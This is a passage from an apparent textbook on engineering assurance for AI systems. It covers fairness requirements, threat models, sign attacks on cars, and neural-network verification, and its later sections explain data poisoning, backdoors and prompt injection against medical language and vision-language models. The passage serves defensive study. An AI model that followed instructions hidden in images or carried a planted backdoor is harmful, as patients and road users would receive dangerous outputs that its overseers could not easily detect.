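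The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. If the developers had identified people who cross outside crosswalks as an affected group, they would have needed a requirement that the software track them and a test of that requirement. That might not have saved Herzberg, because other protections also failed that night. But without such a requirement, the software could pass all its developers' tests and still be unable to handle something pedestrians do every day.

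### What IEEE 7000 adds

In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard for dealing with ethical concerns during design. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the same text, adopted as an international standard. The standard sets out five processes: exploring the context of use, finding and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, designing against risks to those requirements, and managing transparency.

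*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes a method for finding values that a developer might overlook. The project team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions: what the system would do to people if many used it, how it would change their character in the long run, and which of the team's own moral priorities it would affect. When innovation students applied the method to a Viennese telemedicine start-up, they identified 54 ways the platform could harm values and 63 ways it could promote them.

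Spiekermann and Winkler also warn against starting from a ready-made list. Students who had read such a list named privacy as the main ethical issue for a system that tracks elderly customers in a fashion shop, while others who had visited the shop and talked to its customers named helpfulness. One classroom exercise is weak evidence, but a company that begins with the four principles of PRAISE could make the same mistake.

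IEEE 7000 also adds a documented chain from values to engineering. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, the core value is privacy, and one of its qualities is informed consent. The team turns these into an "ethical value requirement" that users can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand. The team could add a threshold, such as nine out of ten passengers who read the notice about the robotaxi's cabin camera being able to explain correctly what it records. Engineers then look for threats to the requirement, such as a passenger who can't read English, and write a system requirement to counter each one. A numbered Value Register records the whole chain. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the product, such as hiring enough people to answer a help button.

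IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021) is weaker on setting numerical thresholds. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the values by criteria such as not using people merely as a means, and the method deliberately avoids trading one value against another. Developers can use the ranking to decide which value to protect first, but not whether to accept a miss rate of 2.5% or 1%. The standard also excludes specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness, so the company has to find its measure elsewhere.

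There is little independent evidence that the method works. Spiekermann and Winkler report that it detects ten times as many potential harms to values as ordinary development does, but Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group that wrote the standard, and Winkler was a member. They acknowledge a limitation at one telemedicine company, where the business purpose was already fixed and managers were reluctant to change course.

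When a system has dozens of requirements, some will contradict each other. For example, an alert that protects a patient's health may reveal something she wanted to keep private. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) turns values into structured rules that software can check for conflicts during design, and uses a network of medical body sensors to show that this is feasible. People still have to negotiate how to resolve the conflicts the software finds.

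### Choosing a measure of fairness

Three measures cover most of what a developer might mean by a fair detector. The first is equal error rates, which require the detector to miss members of every group equally often. The second is a ceiling on the risk to any group, regardless of the risk to the others. The third is improvement for the worst-off group. The illustrative table gives miss rates for the current detector and three possible replacements, with a ceiling of 3%.

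| Detector | Adults | Children | Wheelchair users | Equal rates? | Every group under 3%? | Better for wheelchair users, now worst off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | No | Yes | – |
| A | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | Yes | No | No |
| B | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% | No | Yes | No |
| C | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2.0% | No | No | Yes |

Each replacement passes exactly one test. Detector A achieves equality by getting worse for everyone, which nobody would want. B has the lowest average miss rate if most pedestrians are adults, so a company would probably prefer it, but wheelchair users are slightly worse off than before. C lowers the miss rate for wheelchair users but raises it for children, who become the worst-off group. The third measure therefore needs careful wording. If the company compares the worst rate before with the worst rate after, whichever group it belongs to, C fails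 too, because the worst rate rises from 2.8% to 3.2%.

A sensible requirement might combine a ceiling with a rule that no group may be worse off than it is now. None of the three replacements would pass, and the company would have to keep the current detector while it trained a better one. The drawback is that the rule would also block a detector that saved many adults but was very slightly worse for one small group.

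For the hospital tool, equal error rates can also conflict with equal reliability. Suppose 20% of chest X-rays from patients with known lung disease are urgent, against 5% from other patients. In both groups, the tool ranks 90% of urgent images high and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 images from patients with lung disease, it ranks 180 urgent and 80 non-urgent ones high, so a high ranking is right 69% of the time. Out of 1,000 images from other patients, it ranks 45 urgent and 95 non-urgent ones high, so a high ranking is right only 32% of the time. Radiologists may learn to distrust high rankings in the second group. As long as the tool wrongly ranks some images high and urgency is more common in one group, the company can't equalise both the error rates and the reliability of a high ranking.

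### German and European advice on sharing road risk

Two expert bodies have considered how automated vehicles should distribute risk. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport minister, published 20 rules in 2017. The commission considered automated driving justifiable only if it was expected to cause less harm than human drivers. For unavoidable accidents, it ruled out any distinction between people based on personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. It also held that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who play no part in creating them.

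An expert group convened by the European Commission published its own 20 recommendations in 2020. It went further on groups of road users, saying that no category should face a greater risk of harm from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also recommended correcting existing inequalities in vulnerability, and accepted that a vehicle may have to behave differently around pedestrians or cyclists to give them the same protection as others.

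The German comparison with human drivers concerns total harm, whereas the European recommendation caps the risk to each group at the level posed by human drivers. The two bodies' positions on treating people differently are compatible, because the German ban concerns only whom the car hits when it can't avoid hitting someone. A car that slows down for children near a school is distinguishing by age, but it makes such a collision less likely and doesn't choose between victims.

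### Putting a number on "disproportionate"

The Department for Transport's draft principle against a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group sets no numerical limit, so others must choose one. Suppose the robotaxi company decides that the detector may miss children at most a quarter more often than adults. An encounter is an occasion when someone steps into the road ahead of the car. The detector misses adults in 2% of encounters, a rate the company treats as known, so the limit for children is 2.5%. These figures are illustrative, and higher than the earlier ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

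A test in which the detector misses 2% of children doesn't yet show that the true rate is below 2.5%, because the result may have been lucky. Engineers can calculate an upper bound that allows for luck. With an observed miss rate *p* in *n* encounters, the usual approximation for a one-sided 95% bound is:

*p* + 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If *p* is 0.02, the bound falls to 0.025 when *n* is about 2,100. An exact calculation requires several hundred more encounters. The company should also allow for chance variation in the results. Even if the true rate is exactly 2%, about half of all tests will produce a higher rate, and a test with 2,100 encounters would then fail. With roughly 5,000 encounters, such a detector would pass about four times in five.

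The encounters also have to be independent. Suppose the company has 2,100 images of only 300 children, seven of each. If the detector misses a child in one image, it will probably miss her in the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same child, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4. The 2,100 images then count as only 525 independent encounters, and the upper bound is about 3%.

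Passing this test would still not make children as safe as adults. Suppose the detector misses 2% of both groups, and a miss injures 5% of the adults involved but 10% of the children. In 1,000 encounters with each group, the car would injure 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 adult and 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 children. For equal risk, the detector could miss only 1% of children. Showing that it meets this lower ceiling would also take more evidence. If the detector actually missed 0.8% of children, the company would need about 5,400 encounters with them to bring the bound down to 1%.

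The word "increase" suggests a comparison with the roads before the taxis arrived, so the principle may not require equal risk. If human drivers injure 1.5 adults and 3 children per 1,000 such encounters, the taxis reduce both risks by a third. No group's risk has increased, yet children still face twice as much risk as adults. The company needs to record which comparison it chose, and ideally report both.

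### What tests of pedestrian detectors have found

Published results suggest that a 2% miss rate for children would be hard to achieve with a camera alone. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as children or adults, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the 591 children and 23.75% of the 19,524 adults, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

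Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. That may explain the gap, but it doesn't reduce the risk to children. A developer could respond with a higher-resolution camera or a lower speed near schools.

Their results also show why the choice of measure matters. The detector with the smallest age gap, CSP, missed 50.42% of children and 37.74% of adults. Faster RCNN had a much larger gap but missed only 26.06% of children and 5.24% of adults. A company that compared only the age gaps would choose CSP, even though it missed almost twice as many children as Faster RCNN.

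The differences by gender and skin tone were smaller. Overall, the detectors missed women 1.19 percentage points more often than men, but the difference was not statistically significant. At night, the gap grew to 3.37 points and was significant, which is a good reason to set separate requirements for day and night. The average gap by skin tone was 0.44 points and not significant, and the three detectors with a significant gap missed light-skinned people more often. But *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a test of two detectors in which the rate of correct predictions was higher for light-skinned people, so developers can't assume that either result applies to their own detectors.

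A newer study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), looked at posture instead. It tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, with straight elbows, or seen from the side. The last bias is especially important because people seen from the side are often crossing the road. Hidden legs and hips reduced detection more than a hidden head. One detector, Cascade R-CNN, had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest bias, so accuracy and fairness don't always conflict.

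These miss rates depend heavily on the confidence threshold, the score a detection must reach before the system counts it. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of pedestrians at the lowest threshold and 10.8% at the highest. Another detector, ALFNet, missed 7.17% at the lowest and 60.62% at the highest. A requirement should therefore specify the threshold the cars will use and a limit on false alarms, since a very low threshold makes the car brake for shadows.

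With so many pedestrians, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a difference. Cohen's *h* suits their purpose but would make a poor safety requirement. If a detector missed 0.1% of adults and 1% of children, it would miss children ten times as often, yet *h* would be about 0.14, below the 0.2 that statisticians conventionally call "small".

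Both studies tested published research models on still images. A commercial robotaxi can follow a person over many frames and check its cameras against lidar, so it should miss far fewer people. Neither study reports results for wheelchair users, so a company that wants to make claims about them will have to collect its own data.

### Requirements that resist measurement

An error rate can't fully measure consent, dignity or meaningful human control. A company can still gather evidence about them, as long as it doesn't treat that evidence as equivalent to them.

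For consent, the company can test whether passengers understand the camera notice and whether they can refuse filming and still get a ride. The number of refusals is hard to interpret, because if nobody refuses, passengers may be content or may not have found the opt-out button. Pedestrians have no such button, so the best available evidence for them is a record of consultation that includes the objections and what the company changed in response. Corrêa and Mönig want all potentially affected people, including vulnerable groups, involved in decisions and development, which would give objectors a say before the design is fixed.

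Dignity is even harder to test. A wheelchair user may travel safely but feel humiliated if the car announces to people on the street that she needs extra time to board. The company can turn that example into a testable rule that the car shows such messages only on a private screen. It would find such examples through interviews and trial rides with disabled passengers. Complaint figures are a weak substitute, since people who feel humiliated often don't complain.

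Meaningful human control requires people who notice errors and have the time, knowledge and authority to correct them. Suppose radiologists override 3% of the X-ray tool's rankings. This could mean that the tool is right about the other 97%, or that the radiologists have stopped checking. The hospital could learn more by simulating a shift with a normal workload, deliberately ranking 50 urgent images too low and counting how many the radiologists find in time. It could also ask them whether they feel free to disagree with the tool. A good result would support the claim of human control for that department and workload, but not for a night shift when one radiologist covers three sites.

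The assurance case should keep the claim's original wording, such as "radiologists have meaningful control over the order of the queue", with the simulation and the interviews as evidence. If the company replaces the claim with "radiologists find 80% of planted errors", managers may train staff to spot planted errors. Those who judge the evidence sufficient should sign that judgement and state what would change their minds, for example a real case in which a radiologist noticed a wrong ranking but felt unable to override it.

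## Describing the attacker

In the robotaxi's argument, the company claims that the pedestrian detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians in any group during an attack. Nobody can test that claim until the company says which attacks it means. The detector may withstand a teenager with a marker pen but fail against an engineer who has stolen its parameters. A claim that a system "resists attacks", with no further detail, is either too vague to check or false, because someone with enough access could replace the software. A threat model makes the claim testable by stating what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change.

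### Writing a threat model

The table gives an illustrative threat model for each invented system.

| Entry | Printed pattern against the robotaxi | Poisoned training data for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the detector miss a wheelchair user as a taxi approaches | Make the tool give low rankings to urgent images from patients with pacemakers |
| Knowledge | Published research and public detectors, but not the company's own model | The general type of model, and which patients have pacemakers |
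| Access | Clothing and posters in the street; no access to the car's electronics | Labels on the images that one hospital contributes |
| Budget | £2,000 and one month | Spare moments at work over six months |
| Chances to retry | About 50 passing taxis before somebody notices | One, when the company next retrains the model |

An attack is "white-box" if the attacker knows the model's parameters and "black-box" if not. A black-box attacker can still try a transfer attack, designing a pattern on a similar public model in the hope that it also works on the real one. Keeping the model secret therefore gives less protection than a company might expect.

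The last row is easy to forget when writing a threat model, but it can determine whether an attack succeeds. If an attack works once in 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker who can't buy a robotaxi has to practise in the street, where the company has some chance of noticing.

The entries about what the attacker can't do matter just as much. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe hospital insiders, such as radiology technicians, who can add or alter training data during their normal work. They may want to harm a chosen group of patients or to gain personally. They cannot touch the model's code, the training system or the deployed product. Each of these limits is a claim that could be false. If technicians share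 a password that opens the training server, for example, the threat model is wrong, and so is any test result that depends on it.

### The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434

Manufacturers usually follow ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard, for the risk assessment under UN Regulation 155. Its analysis turns such descriptions into a ranked list of risks in seven steps, shown here for the printed pattern.

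1. The engineers list the assets that need protection and the damage that could follow if someone compromised them. One asset is the detector's output, and the damage is that a taxi fails to brake for a pedestrian.
2. They describe how someone could cause this damage. Here, a person displays a pattern that makes the output wrong.
3. They rate the impact on road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for safety, finances, operation of the vehicle and privacy.
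4. They trace the attack path, which is the sequence of actions from preparing the pattern to bringing it in front of a taxi.
5. They rate the feasibility of that path as high, medium, low or very low.
6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. They decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or retain it.

Feasibility replaces probability, as exploitability does in the FDA's cybersecurity guidance. One method rates the "attack potential", the effort an attack requires. Engineers award points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs, so a low total means an easy attack. In *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite trace the method's use as a proxy for likelihood in vehicles to EVITA, a European research project.

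Suppose the pattern takes a month to develop (4 points), requires an expert (6), relies on public information (0), and needs easy access to a street (1) and an ordinary printer (0). The total is 11, which is high on an illustrative scale where scores up to 13 mean high feasibility and 14 to 19 mean medium. If the attack worked only for someone who had the company's confidential model (another 7 points), the total would be 18, or medium. If somebody then published a tool that let beginners do the expert's part, the total would fall to 12 and the rating would become high, even though the taxi had not changed.

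### Adding ethical harms to the ratings

The four impact categories cover more than physical injury, but they don't show who gets hurt. An attack that endangers pedestrians at random and one that endangers only wheelchair users can both be rated "severe" for safety. Loss of control is also hard to assign to a category. Cobos and colleagues mention kidnapping as an indirect safety consequence that traditional safety analysis doesn't cover, and a passenger whom an attacker locks in a moving taxi may arrive physically unharmed.

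ISO/SAE 21434 lets a company add categories if it documents them. The robotaxi company could add one for unequal harm and one for loss of control. It might rate unequal harm as severe if the attack at least doubles one group's risk of injury relative to everyone else's, and as major if one group loses the service while others keep it. It might rate loss of control as severe if passengers cannot stop the car or believe they cannot. The ratings in the table are illustrative.

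| Attack | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy | Unequal harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern hides wheelchair users from the detector | Severe | Negligible | Moderate | Negligible | Severe | Negligible |
| False road closures keep taxis out of one poor district | Negligible | Negligible | Moderate | Negligible | Major | Moderate |
| False message says the stop button is broken | Moderate | Negligible | Moderate | Negligible | Negligible | Severe |
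| Thief copies trip records | Negligible | Moderate | Negligible | Severe | Moderate | Negligible |

Suppose all four attacks are highly feasible, and the company's rules assign a risk value of 3 to a moderate impact, 4 to a major one and 5 to a severe one. The company has to reduce any risk rated 4 or more. With only the four standard categories, the false road closures and the false message about the stop button both score 3, so the company may accept both risks. The added categories raise the road closures to 4 and the stop button message to 5, so the company has to reduce both.

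Privacy already has its own category, though the rating depends on whose privacy the engineers imagine. Most trip records are dull, but a record of a ride to a refuge for victims of domestic violence could put the passenger in danger. The company should therefore rate a leak of these records by the people it would expose most.

The highest rating in a row should determine the impact, because an average would let several negligible entries dilute a severe one. Representatives of the affected groups should help define the levels, since an engineer with a car may underestimate how serious an afternoon without taxi service is for a patient on her way to dialysis. The drawback is that a company could end up rating nearly everything severe, and could then no longer use the ranking to decide what to fix first. The same two columns can go into the security risk assessment for the X-ray tool.

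### Altered inputs and spoofed sensors

In an altered-input attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. The change may be physical, like a sticker on a sign, or digital, like edited pixels in an X-ray. Sensor spoofing uses false signals, such as laser pulses that make lidar detect an object that isn't there, while jamming drowns out the true signal. A company needs different evidence for each type of attack. For example, a camera may show no object where a spoofed lidar detects one, but a printed pattern is a real object, and a check that the camera is working properly would find nothing wrong.

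*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial car system using altered traffic signs in real driving conditions. One success does not show how often such attacks work. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues set out to measure this on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

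The attacker in one study doesn't know the car's software, designs stickers on public models and wants the car to miss a sign. The study reproduced three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. With two sign types and two public models, this gave 30 combinations that the cars could handle, and each was tested in three drives. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

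Three runs per combination are too few to estimate success rates precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. The tests also took place on a sunny rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour. At street speeds the system would capture fewer images of each sign, which might help an attacker, though motion blur might spoil the pattern.

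Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they passed its position, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign, and a sticker defeats each with a probability of 90%, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign has a 10% probability of fooling the car at each of ten independent chances, it succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

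By this stricter measure, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the model. This is less reassuring for pedestrians than for stop signs, because a car can safely assume that a stop sign is still where it was a minute ago but can't assume this about a child. The robotaxi company would therefore need its own evidence that tracking people over many frames gives similar protection.

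### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns an error. If the error appears only when an input contains a particular feature, such as a certain mark in the corner of an image, the attacker has planted a backdoor, and the feature is its trigger.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general language model to a task, and then tested the models on real patient notes. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases after fine-tuning on clean examples and in 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. In a separate test, the rate at which it recommended dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

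Ordinary tests would have missed most of this. On three standard sets of medical questions, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored from 6.5 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher than the clean ones. A hospital that accepted a model based on these scores would have no reason to suspect that the model had stopped recommending vaccines.

It is less clear how much data an attacker has to control. For the comparison on medical questions, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on poisoned examples, and report that the attack needs a substantial number of them. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, whatever the size of the dataset. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites a finding that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million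 to 13 billion parameters. These findings may be compatible, since a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger changes a model much less than a new attitude to vaccination does. For an assurance case, it is safer to assume that poisoned samples are no less effective in a large dataset.

An attacker who can modify the finished model doesn't need to alter its training data, so this kind of attack requires a separate threat model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters, while the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

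### Attacks on one group of patients

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed that poisoning can make an X-ray model miss disease in a chosen group. They used 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for signs of pneumonia. For each of 17 groups, defined by sex, age or both, they changed between 5% and 100% of the group's positive labels to "no finding", trained a model on the altered data and tested it on images with correct labels.

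Patients aged up to 20 were the most vulnerable age group. When the attack changed 75% of their positive labels, the model missed significantly more of their pneumonia cases, but its overall performance didn't change significantly. Their images made up only 6% of the training set. The effect was imperfectly selective, since an attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60. Results for the oldest patients were too sparse to use.

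A fairness test that only compared miss rates between groups might also have failed to detect the attack, even though young patients were worse off than they would have been with clean data. With half of the labels changed, the model's miss rate for young patients was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate. With three quarters changed, it was 5 points above, and Kulkarni and colleagues found no statistically significant gap. A company would do better to compare each group's results with its earlier ones, using test labels that the attacker could not have reached.

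An overall test can miss an attack that harms only a small group of patients. Suppose the tool's sensitivity, the share of urgent cases it ranks high, is 90% for every group, and the company accepts any version that reaches 85% overall. An attack then cuts sensitivity to 60% for patients with pacemakers, who make up 10% of urgent cases. Out of 1,000 urgent images, the tool now gives a high rank to 810 of the 900 from other patients and 60 of the 100 from patients with pacemakers. The total is 870, or 87%, so the tool passes, even though missed cases among patients with pacemakers have risen from 10 to 40.

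The attacker could lower *g*, the tool's sensitivity for patients with pacemakers, much further. The overall sensitivity is (0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × *g*), so the tool keeps passing until *g* drops below 40%. An overall threshold allows more harm when the group is smaller. If patients with pacemakers made up only 5% of urgent cases, the tool would pass even if it missed all of them, because 0.95 × 90% is 85.5%.

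Testing the group separately would catch a drop this large with few images. Suppose the company tests 20 urgent images from patients with pacemakers and rejects the tool if it ranks fewer than 15 of them high. The company would reject the attacked tool about 87% of the time and one that had not been attacked only about 1% of the time. Detecting smaller drops would take many more images. The test would also miss a backdoor unless the images happened to contain the trigger.

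### Hidden instructions

Some newer models take instructions in ordinary language and can also read text within images. They don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from text that somebody else has placed in the documents or images they read. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in one of those documents or images, which requires no access to the model itself.

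In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used hidden text to tell four general-purpose models to describe an organ as healthy. The images came from 18 patients, all with confirmed cancers. Across 594 attacks, the share of tumours missed rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest miss rate under attack. In some versions, the text was too faint or too small for a person to notice easily. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer didn't solve the problem. Instructing the models to behave ethically cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not significantly help the other three.

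Clusmann and colleagues suggest several ways an attacker could reach the model. Patients often bring images on a disc from an outside clinic, and a malicious browser extension could alter a request on its way to the model. The threat model for such a system therefore has to include people who have never entered the hospital's network.

Surgical video seems to be vulnerable too. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of four models on 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. Misleading text that stayed on screen throughout the clip cut the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 50%, and that of the weakest, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, from 65% to 24%. Brief text did less damage to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still scored 71% or more. The attacks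 caused false alarms as well as misses, with models reporting bleeding where there was none. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the two studies, and the figures do not show how today's models would perform.

The robotaxi's detector outputs only the positions of people, so it can't follow a written instruction. Such instructions would become a risk if the company let a vision-language model plan the route around an obstacle or summarise camera footage for the control room. Anyone with a cardboard sign could then put text in front of the model at almost no cost. The medical results are a reason to test for this attack, but they don't establish how often it would succeed against a moving car, whose cameras would capture the sign from changing angles for a few seconds.

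### How likely are such attacks outside the laboratory?

Attackers who target the AI itself are probably rare. Most published sign attacks failed on most of the commercial cars tested. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign can steal the sign instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and also affects human drivers. In medicine, Abtahi and colleagues describe their attack scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents". Criminals who already make money by locking hospitals out of their records would gain little from quietly worsening an X-ray queue.

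Others consider the threat serious enough to prepare for now. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), an American coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations issued guidance in November 2025 that names poisoned models and adversarial attacks as threats requiring dedicated defences. The guidance shows that the coalition is concerned, but not that attacks have happened. A better argument for preparing is that a poisoned model looks much like an ordinarily biased one. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning, and sometimes years. Nobody has measured this delay, but if the estimate is roughly right, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. A disgruntled insider or a hostile state may also have non-financial motives.

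Average success rates can mislead both attackers and defenders. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that averages in poisoning research mix easy targets with hard ones. The traffic-sign average of 6.67% has the same problem and describes none of the four cars. Three resisted every attack, while the fourth failed completely in two of its 12 combinations, so an attacker who can choose will pick the fourth.

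The difference is especially important for the robotaxi company because all its taxis run the same detector. If a pattern works on one taxi, it will probably work on the whole fleet until the company changes the software. The company can't tell from published averages whether its taxi resembles the three resistant cars or the fourth, so it has to test its own.

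## Proving that a neural network resists small changes to its input

Each failed attack on the robotaxi's pedestrian detector shows only that one pattern didn't fool it, and somebody may still find one that does. A mathematical proof can show that no change within a stated limit will fool the detector. Engineers call this guarantee certified robustness. How well it protects pedestrians depends mostly on the limit, because real attackers can make changes that exceed it.

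### What a verifier has to prove

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It starts from one image *x* that the network classifies correctly as class *y*. The network computes a score *f* for each class and picks the highest. Let *D* be the set of all images within a distance ε of *x*. The verifier has to show that:

for every image *x*′ in *D* and every other class *i*, *f*<sub>y</sub>(*x*′) − *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*′) ≥ 0

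Two measures of distance are common. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, so a limit of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two steps on the 0–255 scale. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a big change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them.

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown" for a given property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and as complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness matters more than completeness in an assurance case, because an unsound verifier can put a false claim into the case, whereas an incomplete one wastes effort by failing to prove true claims.

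### Intervals and splitting on a tiny network

The basic methods fit on a network with two inputs and this score:

score = 1 − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose both inputs are 0.5 and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports a person if the score is at least 0.7.

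The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2, and the score is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. That is below 0.7, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is too low because it allows both ReLUs to equal 0.2 at once, which would require each input to be larger than the other.

Branch-and-bound removes the impossible case by splitting the problem. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.8. If *x*₂ is larger, the ReLUs swap roles and the same bound holds. These two cases cover every input, so the verifier has proved that the score is at least 0.8. This is the true minimum, since inputs of 0.6 and 0.4 produce it.

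Each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases when splitting, so 30 of them can produce 2³⁰, or about a billion, cases. Modern verifiers therefore compute tighter bounds first, which lets them rule out most cases early. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line 0.5*z* + 0.1. If *z* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, the two ReLUs add up to at most (0.5*z* + 0.1) + (−0.5*z* + 0.1) = 0.2, because the *z* terms cancel. This proves the minimum of 0.8 without any splitting. In large networks the terms rarely cancel completely, so the verifier still has to split.

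### How far the tools have come

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests the leading verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks. The previous year's contest had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

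The smallest networks in 2026 had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). It proved the desired property in 1,982 problems (59%) and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on six benchmarks.

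| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers on small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
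| A large photograph classifier, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The aircraft networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Some of the original proofs took days, but three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Planners with a few inputs of this kind are much easier to verify than networks that process camera images.

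A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem on the largest network, though some of those problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. It failed on more than a third of the problems for vision transformers, a type of network whose arithmetic is harder to bound, with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The tiny sentence classifiers account for nearly a third of all the problems and raise the overall share solved, which falls to 91% without them.

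The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for the robotaxi company because no tool proved a network robust for any sign. But the tests used only nine images, each with five limits on how much it could change, which is too few to support an estimate for signs in general. The networks tested also used heavily simplified arithmetic, which a taxi's network might not.

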